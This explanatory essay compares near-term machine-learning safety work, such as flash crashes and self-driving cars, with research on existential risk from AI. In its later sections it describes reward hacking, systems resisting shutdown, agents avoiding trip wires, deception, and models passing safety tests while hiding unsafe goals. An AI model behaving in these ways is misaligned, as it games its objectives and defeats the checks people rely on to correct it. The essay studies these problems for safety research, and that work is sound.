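# Near-term machine-learning safety problems as grounds for safety research: flash crashes, self-driving cars and the case for present payoffs

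## What counts as a near-term safety problem

In machine learning, an optimisation procedure adjusts a large set of numbers, the model's weights, until the program does well on a body of examples. These weights, rather than rules written by a person, then determine how the program handles new cases. Researchers in machine-learning safety study how such systems cause harm and how to prevent it. For about a decade they have disagreed over what to work on. Some study systems already in use, or close to it, and the usual examples are share-trading programs and self-driving cars. Others study AI systems more capable than any that exist, because they think such systems could end human civilisation or permanently cripple it. The disagreement centres on a claim near-term researchers often make, that their work prevents harm today and also gives the field better theory and more credibility for dealing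 with whatever comes later.

### Two standard examples

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell steeply and recovered within about half an hour. Staff of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reported in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) that the main indices, already down more than 4% on the day, dropped a further 5 to 6% in minutes before rebounding. At its lowest point the Dow Jones Industrial Average was down nearly 1,000 points, and CNNMoney (2010) put the temporary loss of market value at $1 trillion. Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*, his statement as a CFTC commissioner, did not blame any single cause. Bad economic news from Europe had unsettled the markets all day and buyers were growing scarce when one institutional firm used a program to sell 75,000 futures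 contracts worth more than $4 billion. The program was an execution algorithm, which split the large order into small ones and sent them to market by a rule. A very fast, deep fall in prices with a quick recovery is now called a flash crash, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists the 2010 case among the best-known examples of automated agents in a feedback loop.

Whenever a self-driving car moves, it divides the risk of injury between its passengers and everyone else. This risk distribution changes with, for example, how much room the car leaves a cyclist or how fast it passes a bus stop. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, ask how the car should weigh a small probability of injury to a person against the near certainty of a large material cost. The more famous version is the trolley-type dilemma, named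 after the philosophers' runaway trolley, in which the car must harm one party or another. But a car has to recognise what is in front of it before it can weigh any harms. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, give the example of a stop sign, which may be tilted, half hidden or shown on an LED display, and which a car should ignore on a shirt or the side of a bus. Mistakes in such long-tail events, which are too rare for training or testing to cover well, can be fatal.

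### Where the line runs

A near-term safety problem is a risk of unintended harm from a system that is in use or soon will be. "Near-term" refers to when the system is used, and the harm can be brief or lasting. The 2010 flash crash was over within the hour, whereas a racially biased program that scores criminal defendants affects people for as long as their sentences last. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, takes the second example from Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft.

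The word "unintended" is harder to define. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes an accident as a situation in which a designer had an objective in mind but the system did something harmful and unexpected. The paper lists privacy, fairness, security and deliberate abuse separately, as related problems. But a developer whose model discriminates has usually not set out to discriminate, so a biased model can meet the paper's description of an accident, and it counts as a near-term safety problem under the definition above. This matters because Crawford was writing about discrimination and inequality, not flash crashes, when she complained that warnings about superhuman machines were a distraction.

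Long-horizon safety research concerns systems more capable than today's. Its main purpose is to prevent an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. The second kind covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose control over what becomes of them.

Alignment is the task of making a system pursue what people actually want. Hendrycks and colleagues describe it as building models that represent and safely optimise hard-to-specify human values. Russell and colleagues give a simple example of how this goes wrong. A robot vacuum cleaner that is asked to clean up as much dirt as possible, and that can empty its own container, will repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. This is specification gaming, in which a system meets the letter of a stated goal while defeating its purpose. The vacuum cleaner is a near-term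 problem, but Russell and colleagues also expect very capable systems to try to manipulate their own reward signals, so alignment includes both near-term and longer-term problems.

Most of the field's headings cover both short-term and long-term problems. Russell and colleagues sorted research into short-term and long-term priorities, and the same four computer science topics appear in both lists.

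| Topic | Systems in use or close to it | Much more capable systems |
|---|---|---|
| Verification: does the system satisfy its formal specification? | Prove properties of software such as an operating-system kernel, and where possible of self-driving cars | Verify systems that modify or improve themselves, where Gödel's incompleteness theorem blocks the obvious method |
| Validity: does a system that meets its specification still behave badly? | Work out what good behaviour means in a particular field, such as driving | Learn how a machine's versions of human concepts hold up in radically new settings |
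| Security: can outsiders manipulate it? | Detect intrusions and analyse hostile software | Build containers for systems that might misbehave |
| Control: can people correct it once it runs? | Design the handover between automated navigation and a human driver | Design systems that do not resist shutdown or a change of purpose |

An answer to a problem in the middle column may not help with the problem on the right, even though the two share a heading. For example, a proof about a fixed kernel does not remove the Gödel obstacle for self-modifying systems.

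### How loosely the trading example fits

The 2010 flash crash is an odd example for machine-learning safety, because writers usually describe the programs of that day as fixed rules. In CNNMoney's summary of the regulators' findings, the selling program sent in more orders as trading volume rose. A person can write that rule in one line, so no model has to learn it from data. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) still described algorithmic trading as "rules-based" and found no sign that autonomous AI trading models were in widespread production. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) similarly says that high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade at great speed and hold positions only briefly, used algorithms rather than AI agents to exploit the market's imbalances that afternoon. The boundary is a little blurred in practice, since the Bank of England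 reports that some firms already use established AI techniques, such as decision trees, to improve the predictions that feed their trading strategies.

This limits what we can learn from the crash about machine learning. Hendrycks and colleagues hold that learned weights are inscrutable, that short patches cannot rid them of errors, and that safety methods for ordinary software will probably not generalise to them. If they are right, the crash is weak evidence about failures that come from learning. It is much better evidence about what happens when many automated systems react to one another faster than people can step in, which requires no learning. They use the crash in roughly that way, writing of "automated trading systems" in 2010 and turning to autonomous vehicles for their example of modern machine learning. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*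 (2025) stretches the case further and treats it as a precedent for gradual loss of control, on the grounds that the market collapsed within minutes after adopting automated trading over several years.

Self-driving cars fit the label "machine-learning safety problem" better than the 2010 flash crash does, since developers train them on enormous amounts of driving data. But they may fit it only partly. Russell and colleagues expected that ethicists and computer scientists would have to design simplified rules for a car's decisions in critical situations, and such rules would be written by hand, like those in a 2010 trading program.

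### Three claims in one

Researchers who justify near-term work by its wider benefits conflate three claims that can be true or false independently. The first, present payoff, is that the work prevents harm or improves performance in systems people use today. The second, transfer, is that a method, theory or institution carries over from today's systems to more capable ones. The third, standing, is that near-term work raises the field's credibility, as measured by publications, posts, funding and influence on policy.

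Safety work can be useful now without contributing to alignment research. A circuit breaker, a rule that halts or limits trading when prices move too far too fast, could save investors a great deal of money without teaching anyone anything about alignment. Theoretical work can have long-term value without an immediate use. Russell and colleagues point out that the guarantees of statistical learning theory apply mostly to simplified settings, and even there require prohibitively large samples. Such results won't protect passengers in self-driving cars this year, but later researchers may build on them.

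Researchers' standing is the hardest of the three to define, partly because it is easy to confuse with public trust in the machines. Amodei and colleagues warn that small accidents could cause a justified loss of trust in automated systems. That is a reason to prevent accidents, but people can trust their cars without thinking any better of those who study AI catastrophe. Baum cites the AI researcher Nils Nilsson on colleagues who avoided work on advanced future AI for fear of losing their respectability. By that account, near-term work might earn researchers respect simply because it isn't speculative, regardless of whether it makes cars safer.

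The evidence also differs. Accident records and market data bear on present payoff. Testing transfer requires trying the method on a more capable system, or at least showing why it should still work there. Grants, jobs and legislation are evidence of standing. In every case, the relevant measure is the counterfactual effect, the difference the work makes compared with what would have happened without it. Car makers have commercial reasons to keep their vehicles from hitting people, so safety researchers cannot take credit for every collision avoided.

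### From the 2015 open letter to 2026

Baum traces the split to the years after the first predictions of human-level AI failed, when most researchers turned to narrow applications and a minority kept pursuing general intelligence. The current debate took shape in January 2015 with the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The institute, a non-profit that works on existential risks, had just held a conference in Puerto Rico. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from a Cambridge existential-risk centre, is dated 11 January and reports that the signatories included more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers. The number of signatories later passed 11,000. Four days after the notice, Elon Musk announced $10 million for research grants in the spirit of the letter, according to the campaign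 group Stop Killer Robots.

The letter called for research to make increasingly capable systems robust and beneficial, and the priorities document by Russell and colleagues gave examples of that research. The wording was broad enough for people who disagreed about almost everything in AI's longer-term future to sign. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, signed it, though by Baum's account he suggested in 2016 that AI more than 25 years away was not worth attention.

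*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* followed in June 2016, from researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They proposed five problems that were ready for experiments and explained them through an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quicker route.
- Reward hacking: it switches off its own vision so that it finds no mess.
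- Scalable oversight: it cannot ask a person about every object it might throw away.
- Safe exploration: it must not learn about wet mops and electrical outlets by trial.
- Distributional shift: it carries habits from the office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

In 2021 *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* listed four problems: robustness, monitoring, alignment and "external safety", which Hendrycks and colleagues use to mean risks in how people handle a system, such as cyberattacks. Their definition of the field emphasises "long-term and long-tail risks", so one research programme covers both distant catastrophes and rare events such as an upside-down stop sign. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of the 2016 problems to real cases and looks for what the framework leaves out.

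In 2016 Amodei and colleagues named growing autonomy as a trend that would make safety problems worse. As late as April 2025, the Bank of England described agentic systems, which act on their own to reach a goal, as not yet widespread. By 2026, agents in use were causing incidents that researchers had once discussed as future cases. The two standard examples, flash crashes and self-driving cars, have also begun to change. The 2010 flash crash involved rule-following programs, while *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026) reports tests of up to 800 trading agents built on language models, in a simulated market where one asset trades for one hour. One of the simulated shocks is a sell program like the one in 2010. On its own it makes the price fall 9.2% and recover within minutes, and the experimenters measure how far the price falls with different numbers of agents present.

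### The positions

Amodei and colleagues, among others, hold that practical research on current systems helps against both short-term and long-term risks. Researchers who put existential risk first reply that much more capable systems will pose different problems, which somebody has to work on directly. Crawford and other critics want attention on present harms because people are suffering them now, which they consider reason enough. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher, thinks the future is too uncertain to plan for and has compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Baum would instead divide people who care about AI's effects on society, whether near or distant, from those who pursue AI for its intellectual interest.

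## The case for safety research that pays now

The case for working on current systems rests on five premises:

- Systems in use, or about to be, can do serious harm by accident.
- Many of these accidents have general causes and are not just one designer's blunder.
- The same causes will operate in much more capable systems and do more damage there.
- Researchers learn faster from problems they can test.
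- Many more people will work on such problems than on existential risk, and the field needs them.

Russell and colleagues argued mainly that today's problems recur in more capable systems. Amodei and colleagues argued for studying general causes and testable problems. Dan Hendrycks, lead author of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, argued for a much larger field. Critics rarely reject all five premises. For example, a researcher worried about extinction can agree that self-driving cars sometimes kill people but doubt that fixing them teaches anyone how to control a machine smarter than its makers.

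### What a proof of safety leaves out

Russell and colleagues describe verification as building a system right and validity as building the right system. They write that self-driving cars and trading systems have raised interest in designs with strong guarantees. They cite a 1994 warning by Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni that society will reject autonomous agents without "some credible means of making them safe". Etzioni later became a sceptic about long-term risk.

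A guarantee of this kind is a theorem about a design. The theorem is that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ (phi), the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ (psi). For a self-driving car, φ might be that the sensors detect every pedestrian within 60 metres and that the tyres grip the road, and ψ that the car never hits a pedestrian. Even if the proof is correct, the car can still do harm in two ways.

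A system proven to satisfy requirement ψ under assumption φ can still fail in two ways. First, φ may be false. On an icy road, for example, the theorem is still true but no longer applies to the car, which may well hit someone. Second, the system may satisfy ψ and still produce a result that people find highly undesirable. Sometimes this happens only because φ has failed, and ψ would have been sensible in the environment the designer expected. In other cases ψ was wrong from the start, as with the robot vacuum cleaner that Russell and colleagues borrow from Russell and Norvig's textbook.

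Suppose a cleaning robot's requirement ψ is to clean up as much dirt as possible, and the room holds 100 grams. If the robot cleans once and stops, it collects 100 grams. If it instead empties its container onto the carpet and cleans up again ten times, it collects 1,100 grams. Nothing has malfunctioned, and the room is exactly as the designer assumed. Russell and colleagues propose basing the requirement on how clean the floor is, so that dumping dirt counts against the robot.

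A proof can't catch this kind of mistake, because a verifier checks a design against ψ, and nobody has a separate formal definition of "beneficial" against which to check ψ itself. Software engineers already find that a correct specification can be harder to write than correct code. φ is also harder to state for machines that act in the world, because a robot's designer knows only part of its surroundings, while a programmer knows how the computer running ordinary software works. Russell and colleagues suggest proving that the robot acts correctly given the information it has, but such a proof would not show whether that information is sufficient.

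### The same problems at higher stakes

Russell and colleagues begin their discussion of long-term verification by "reprising the themes of short-term research". Verified low-level software removes whole classes of bugs from anything built on top of it, including a very capable AI system. If researchers also learn how to extend proofs from components to whole systems, even very large systems could have some guarantees. Russell and colleagues also expect the same kind of validity failure to do more harm as systems gain power and autonomy.

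The problem of control changes more between the short and the long term. In a self-driving car, the problem is when and how to return control to a person, and the car has no reason to resist. A more capable system that chooses whichever actions best complete its task has a reason to avoid being switched off or given a different purpose, because either would prevent it from completing that task. Researchers call a system without these tendencies corrigible. Russell and colleagues think work on corrigibility is tractable, but they do not present it as an extension of work on handover in cars.

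They also qualify the claim of continuity. They suggest that research on machine-learning guarantees might have the most long-term value if it concentrates on the unexpected generalisations that would be most troublesome in very general and capable systems, so near-term work chosen without this in mind would be worth less in the long run. They also doubt that anyone could write out human preferences for a broadly capable agent the way near-term machine ethics might for a car. Such an agent might instead learn its values, they suggest, for instance by inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what people want from how they behave. In that case the hand-written rules for cars would not carry over to such an agent, though the question of what a machine should value would be the same.

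Russell and colleagues supported long-horizon research alongside near-term work. They argued that a non-negligible chance of AI that surpasses people at most cognitive tasks justifies additional research now, much as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. Their paper is less useful to someone who must choose between the two.

### Problems that a researcher can test

Amodei and colleagues group their five problems by where the design goes wrong. Negative side effects and reward hacking come from a wrong objective. Scalable oversight, which their abstract calls "scalable supervision", deals with a correct objective that is impractical to check often. In safe exploration and distributional shift, the objective is right but the system does harm while it is learning, or because it learned from poor or unrepresentative data. For each problem, they explain why an obvious fix falls short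 and propose a first experiment.

To stop the cleaning robot from knocking over the vase, the designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but would then have to think of electrical sockets, walls and everything else the robot could damage. A more general fix is to penalise the difference between the room's present state and its initial state, but the robot would then also resist changes made by people. Amodei and colleagues therefore consider comparing the room with how it would have turned out had the robot done nothing. Doing nothing can also cause damage, however, since a robot that suddenly stops acting while carrying a heavy box may drop it.

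A learned penalty for side effects might also carry over between jobs. Painting robots and cleaning robots have different tasks, but neither should knock over furniture. Amodei and colleagues suggest training the penalty separately from the task, so that engineers could reuse it for other tasks. They propose a modest first experiment: putting an agent in a simulated room full of vases, rearranging the vases every time, and seeing whether it learns to avoid them without being told to.

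Amodei and colleagues describe several causes of reward hacking. One is Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good measure once someone makes it a target. A robot's use of bleach normally tracks how much it cleans, but if the designer rewards the use of bleach, the robot may pour it down the drain. Another cause is feedback. A program that shows popular adverts in larger type makes them more popular still, until clicks no longer indicate which adverts are useful. Engineers can usually spot this loop in testing, or replace the program after losing some revenue. Amodei and colleagues expect worse problems from agents that have more complicated rewards and act over longer periods. They treat bad objectives as a research topic rather than a series of individual mistakes because the same few causes appear in such different systems.

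Overseeing an office-cleaning agent can take a lot of time, because the real objective might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for several hours. Nobody can do that for every training example, so the designer uses signals that are easier to check, such as visible dirt. In the proposed experiment, an agent sees its reward in only 10% of episodes but has to perform well in all of them, and the researchers measure whether it learns nearly as quickly as an agent that sees every reward.

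The robot helicopter is a practical example of safe exploration. Its designers can program it to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, whatever it is trying to learn. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all, which is unlikely for an agent that runs a power grid. Amodei and colleagues propose a set of simulated environments with different hidden dangers to test whether an agent can learn to foresee them.

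Distributional shift already causes trouble in speech recognition. A recogniser trained on clean recordings does very badly on noisy ones and is often highly confident in its wrong answers. A better recogniser would still make mistakes but would assign low confidence to answers that were likely to be wrong. Amodei gives a more serious example in a conversation with Seth Baum, published by Conn (2016) in *Transcript*. Google's photo software had labelled black people as gorillas, partly, by his account, because its training data showed mostly white people. This is an ordinary technical failure on unfamiliar data in the scheme of Amodei and colleagues.

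Amodei and colleagues chose problems that were ready for experiments because they thought debates about superintelligent machines can become needlessly speculative and imprecise. In his conversation with Baum, Amodei calls his difference with people who study extreme scenarios "more tactical". He values the "empirical feedback loop", in which a researcher suspects a problem, tests for it, finds that the system has one part of it but not another, and tries again. He is glad that somebody is thinking about the extreme scenarios, which he sees as roughly what happens when a system more powerful than people has the side-effect or reward-hacking problem.

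Amodei also reports that the paper was well received, even by Etzioni, who said that these were "the right people asking the right questions". Amodei thinks much of the earlier doubt came from not knowing how anyone would work on long-term risk. This is some evidence that concrete problems improve the field's standing, but Amodei was describing the reception of his own paper, two months after it came out.

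Amodei and colleagues also acknowledge a limit to the feedback loop. They propose "trip wires", vulnerabilities that engineers plant and monitor to detect any agent that exploits them. But they add that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise a trip wire and avoid it while doing less obvious harm. In that case, good results on today's systems would give engineers false confidence about later ones.

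### Flash crashes and stop signs

Hendrycks and colleagues use both standard examples in their section on rare events. They attribute the 2010 flash crash to automated trading systems that overreacted to market oddities and created a feedback loop. How well the trading records support this account is a separate question. They conclude that computer systems "can both create and succumb to long tail events". Their next paragraph discusses unusual stop signs that self-driving cars can misread.

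The trading programs helped cause the rare event, whereas a self-driving car plays no part in someone holding a stop sign upside down. Hendrycks and colleagues treat both cases as examples of systems that break down outside their designers' experience. They expect the problem to grow because future systems will work in larger, more connected environments with more feedback loops. They call the trouble on the roads "only a preview" of handling rare events in more complicated places. More data had not solved the problem when they wrote, since models trained on petabytes of driving data still failed in rare situations.

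According to Hendrycks and colleagues, commercial incentives make systems only partly robust, and companies seldom design for events outside past experience. Competition can also push firms to cut corners. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX, for which Boeing made unsafe design choices to keep pace with its competitors. Two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people. If this is right, researchers who want to prevent harm that companies wouldn't prevent themselves should study long-tail events rather than everyday driving.

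Hendrycks and colleagues also argue for starting early. They cite a report for the US Department of Defense which found that about 75% of the most critical decisions for a system's safety come early in its development. The early Internet's designers, for example, did not plan for security, and decades of patches have not made up for it. Safety methods also need time for others to find their flaws. Kempe's published proof of the four colour theorem, which concerns the number of colours needed on a map, contained a mistake that no one noticed for years.

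The 75% figure describes the development of individual systems, so it is only suggestive evidence about when a whole research field should start. It also supports an early start on long-horizon research as much as on near-term research. It favours near-term work in particular only if today's systems are an early stage of the ones that will matter most. That is plausible for the large learned models that concern Hendrycks and colleagues, but much less so for the trading rules of 2010.

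### Recruiting people who do not worry about extinction

In a comment published in the Alignment Newsletter, Hendrycks explained that he wrote the paper for the wider machine-learning community. He wrote that making AI safe will take thousands of researchers, and he wanted more than a third of that research community to work on safety. He argued that research agendas concerned only with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability, "will not scale sufficiently" because most academics will not consider them.

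Hendrycks wanted many people working on safety because safe systems require many small improvements, more than a handful of researchers motivated by existential risk can supply. He also argued that more researchers would make safety methods cheaper, so developers would be more likely to use them, and that a community that has not learned to deal with existing risks will be harder to interest in unfamiliar ones. He preferred to attract researchers with interesting problems and prestige rather than with philosophical arguments about alignment, and he told the alignment community to stop looking down on people whose work serves both near-term and long-term safety.

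Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore avoided the term "AGI" in the paper so as not to put readers off. They left existential risk implicit, hinted at it or wrote of "permanent catastrophe". In the comment, Hendrycks explained how each problem connects to existential risk. Robustness to adversaries, for example, matters because a powerful system that pursues a learned approximation of human values will find and exploit errors in that approximation, just as an attacker exploits errors in an image classifier. Detecting anomalies might help to catch a deceptive system. Honest models would make it easier to avoid a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well until it is strong enough to stop doing so.

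A reader could object that this is less than candid, because the paper asks researchers to spend years on certain problems but plays down one of the main reasons its authors chose them. Someone who thinks existential risk from AI is far-fetched might have decided differently had the paper been open about that reason. If such readers later felt misled, the field could lose some of the standing that the strategy was meant to win.

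One reasonable reply is that the paper gives other reasons for each problem, which a researcher can check without knowing anyone's private motives. A more reliable stop-sign detector prevents crashes whether or not its inventor worries about extinction. The authors also didn't hide their interest in the long term. They mention long-term risks in their definition of the field and discuss systems that seek power or deceive the people monitoring them. Hendrycks then published his reasons under his own name. Scientists often present the same work differently to different audiences.

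The reply is more convincing about which problems were chosen than about how they were ranked. If a problem ranks high mainly because of existential risk, readers who don't know this can't judge whether the ranking is right. The comment only partly fixes this, because it reached readers who already took existential risk seriously rather than the academics the paper was meant to recruit.

Leaving out the motive could also weaken the strategy, because recruits may pick the version of a problem that is easiest to publish on. Hendrycks and colleagues describe something like this in research on adversarial robustness. They say most of it deals with attackers who can make only very small changes to an input, although real attackers don't have to keep their changes small, and they urge researchers to study broader attacks. So even research on a popular topic with an obvious link to safety can narrow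 to a convenient special case, and researchers who do not know why the harder version matters have less reason to work on it.

### Other motives for useful work

Baum argues that people can do useful work on AI without caring about the distant future. He had similarly proposed tackling climate change and other catastrophic risks through measures that reduce a long-term risk and also bring benefits people want now. In AI, he would begin by making it normal for researchers to care about how their work affects society. The easiest place to start is with near-term issues such as discrimination or the safety of medical AI, because people can see that these issues matter without believing in speculative machines.

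Baum expects this to help with long-term AI in two ways. Norms tend to last, so researchers who now care about the effects of near-term AI will still care when today's long-term AI becomes near-term. Some of them will also think harder about whose interests count and come to include future generations, which is how many people came to worry about long-term AI. To support the first point, Baum cites the norms against slavery and racism, which have lasted. But by his own account, the habit of valuing research for its intellectual merit alone has lasted too, and the new norm would have to displace it.

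Policy could work in a similar way. Legal scholars who study near-term questions have had to learn some of the technical details, and Baum expects this knowledge to be useful later. Governments that regulate near-term AI will need to hire people who understand it. Institutions for governing AI, and laws written in general terms, could remain relevant after the technology changes.

Baum (2016), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, gives two examples of a negative side effect. In the near term, people may want to stop a drone programmed to kill terrorists from also killing civilians. In the long term, they may want to stop a superintelligence designed to work on the stock market from physically attacking people. Both machines would harm people while pursuing another goal. But the drone's designers know about civilians in advance and can test for the problem, while the superintelligence's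 designers would have to rule out an attack that they may not foresee and could not safely test. The similarity between the two problems therefore doesn't show that a solution to one would help with the other.

Concern for people alive today can also justify work on advanced AI directly. Krakovna (2023), in *Near-term motivation for AGI alignment*, notes that people usually regard such work as "longtermist", meant to preserve humanity's long-term potential. Her title proposes a near-term motive. That motive applies if dangerous systems could arrive within a few decades, because they would then threaten people who are already alive. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) finds a "disturbingly substantive chance" that many people now living will see AI systems permanently disempower humanity. Herd (2024), in *Humanity isn’t remotely longtermist*, argues that most people barely care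 about what might happen even twenty years from now, so arguments about existential risk from AGI should concentrate on the near term to persuade them.

Krakovna and Herd use "near-term" to describe when a possible catastrophe would happen, not which systems researchers should study. Someone could accept everything they say and conclude that researchers should drop self-driving cars and work full time on AGI alignment. Their argument removes one obstacle to recruiting people for long-horizon research, since nobody has to care about distant generations to see the point of it. But it does not show that research on current systems is the best way to prevent the catastrophe. To show that, supporters still need to appeal to transfer or standing.

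### What the position must show

How much supporters have to prove depends on what the researchers would otherwise be doing. Let P be the value of preventing harm today through a near-term project, and L the long-run value of spending the same effort on long-horizon research. Let t be the fraction of L that the near-term project achieves through transfer, and S the long-run value of any standing it brings. For someone who could do either, the near-term project is the better choice if P + tL + S > L, or equivalently, P + S > (1 − t)L.

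People who think preventing extinction matters far more than anything else will put L so high that P hardly counts. To persuade them, supporters of near-term work must show that nearly all of it transfers or that it greatly increases the field's standing. People who give L little weight don't need this evidence, because preventing harm now is enough for them.

Hendrycks's recruits are different because a computer-vision researcher who would never have joined an AGI project gives up no long-horizon research by working on stop signs. If she would otherwise have been making image classifiers slightly more accurate, even a small P or t could make the change worthwhile. The strategy looks much worse if the people it attracts would have done long-horizon research anyway. Its supporters therefore have to show that most of the people involved are new to safety research, that companies would not have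 prevented the same harm, and that methods developed on today's systems keep working on stronger ones.

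## The case that existential risk needs different research

Researchers who prioritize existential risk doubt that methods that keep trading programs or cars safe will also work on a machine that can outwit its makers. If they are right, near-term work achieves only a small fraction, t, of the long-run value through transfer, and someone has to study the more capable systems directly.

### How the two kinds of problem differ

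| | Trading program | Self-driving car | AI that could cause an existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and reversibility of harm | Large financial losses, though prices can recover within the hour | Deaths and injuries, usually a few people at a time | Extinction or permanent loss of control |
| Can people observe failures and correct them? | Yes, from trading records | Yes, from crash investigations | Smaller failures perhaps, but not the final one |
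| Can the system anticipate the safeguard? | Not a program of the 2010 kind, though its owner can | No | Possibly |
| Is there a track record? | Yes | Yes, though a short one for rare events | Only for weaker systems |
| Who bears the cost? | Investors, including some who use no such program | Passengers, other road users and the maker | Everyone, including future generations |

Prices recovered quickly after the 2010 flash crash. A fatal car crash is irreversible for its victims, but everyone else can still respond. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, describe "prepotent" AI, which would take away this ability. A system is prepotent if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and if no group of people could stop or reverse the change, even by unanimous agreement. Such a system need not be more intelligent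 than people in general. A virus, for example, can kill a large animal by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond. Critch and Krueger think most prepotent systems would be deadly unless their makers took great care, because people need particular air, water, food and temperatures, while machines can operate under the sea or on Mars.

Regulators can study the trades after a flash crash and change the market's rules, and a car maker can change the software in all its other cars after a road accident. Critch and Krueger point out that society usually corrects premature deployments through experience, but that nobody can learn from human extinction. People may still see many smaller failures first, and much of the disagreement is about how much they would learn from them.

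A program that sends more orders as trading volume rises does not take circuit breakers into account. The traders who write such programs know about circuit breakers and can adapt their strategies to them, so regulators already face human opponents who plan. A very capable AI might itself plan around its safeguards. AI agents in use by 2026 fall somewhere between the trading program and such an AI. Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, introduces lectures by Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, who says that models that developers penalise for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. The contrast in the table would therefore be less sharp if its near-term examples were today's agents.

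Engineers can estimate a car's crash rate from the miles it has driven. Critch and Krueger similarly estimate the risk of extinction from natural causes, which has not happened in the past 100 centuries. By Laplace's law of succession, an event that has not occurred in n periods has a probability of 1/(n + 2) of occurring in the next one, which gives 1/102, or about 1%, for the coming century. The calculation assumes that the next century's natural hazards will be like those of the past 100 centuries, but a new technology has no comparable record. Near misses by current AI systems provide some evidence, but only about systems too weak to cause extinction.

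Car makers have commercial reasons to prevent crashes, and Critch has argued on similar grounds that industry will do near-term safety work anyway. But Critch and Krueger quote Jason Matheny, who called extinction risks "market failures" because an individual who pays to reduce them sees no perceptible benefit. A developer's staff have some reason to avoid extinction, since they would die too, but they would keep the profits if their gamble succeeded, while about eight billion people shared the risk.

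### Safeguards that stop working

Critch and Krueger say that a solution for autonomous vehicles could improve existential safety if it generalises well to more powerful AI. They worry about near-term solutions that do not generalise but make people feel safe.

Their example is the off switch. Turning off a malfunctioning machine works well for many simple machines, but it could fail for an advanced AI in two ways. The AI might run something society cannot do without, such as food distribution, so that no government would dare to turn it off. Or it might act to prevent people from turning it off. Only the second failure requires a system that plans against its operators. An engineer who had tested the switch many times on weaker systems might not foresee either failure.

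The argument from false security has four premises:

- A safety technique works on current systems.
- It will fail on much more capable ones.
- Developers will trust it there anyway.
- They would have been more careful without it.

All four premises are empirical. Engineers can now test whether a technique works on current systems, but nobody can yet observe whether it fails on a prepotent one, and tests on successive models give only indirect evidence. The other two premises are about how companies behave. Critch and Krueger support them with scenarios rather than data, which is the weakest part of their case. A company racing its competitors might deploy its system whether or not it had a technique it trusted.

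Critch and Krueger also describe how a technique that works could do harm. Suppose researchers learn to make one AI system serve one person well. Companies then have less reason to hold back, and soon many such systems are serving different people, though nobody has studied how the systems affect one another. In a market, for example, each program could follow its owner's instructions perfectly and the combined selling could still make prices collapse. They therefore distinguish the benefits of research from the benefits of deployment. Work on a single system helps later researchers who study many systems, but releasing it early can cause trouble before those researchers have finished.

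A supporter of near-term work can accept all this and conclude that researchers should say which systems their results cover. Critch and Krueger come close to this view, since they regard the question of which techniques will generalise as an important source of research problems. A theorem about an imagined superintelligence could create just as much false security as near-term work, and there would be no accidents to make people doubt it. So the argument is a good guide to using near-term results but a much weaker reason to stop producing them.

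### The first critical attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, make a stronger claim. MIRI is a non-profit that has long worked on risks from superhuman AI. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that most of the danger comes from having to get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time anyone operates a system intelligent enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned.

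Developers can't train a dangerously capable system by letting it try to kill people and then correcting it. They have to train and test systems that are too weak to be dangerous, and the resulting good behaviour has to persist in conditions they have never tested. Yudkowsky accepts that weaker systems can provide all sorts of information, and he thinks people could solve the problem given a hundred years and unlimited retries. But he expects some problems to first appear in systems that are already dangerous.

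Yudkowsky's main example is deception. A system with a goal its developers would disapprove of has a reason to hide that goal once it is clever enough to see that they would change it. He guesses that deception appears about midway through the alignment problems of superintelligence, which would mean that around half of those problems show up only after systems have begun to deceive. He offers this as a guess one might make knowing nothing else, so it isn't an estimate from data.

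In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development into Before and After. Before, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals, and After, it would succeed if it tried. An online supplement to the book, which a commenter reproduces under Boaz Barak's *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), compares the change from Before to After with making a co-worker called Bob the dictator of a country. One could first make him mock dictator of a town, but his good behaviour there would prove little, because the townspeople could still beat him up and take the job away.

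Passing a safety test may be only weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer thinks a model's goals are equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that a safe model passes the test 95% of the time. If an unsafe model is too weak to hide its goals and passes only 20% of the time, a pass raises the probability that the model is safe from 50% to 83%. If an unsafe model recognises the test and passes 90% of the time, a pass raises that probability only to 51%.

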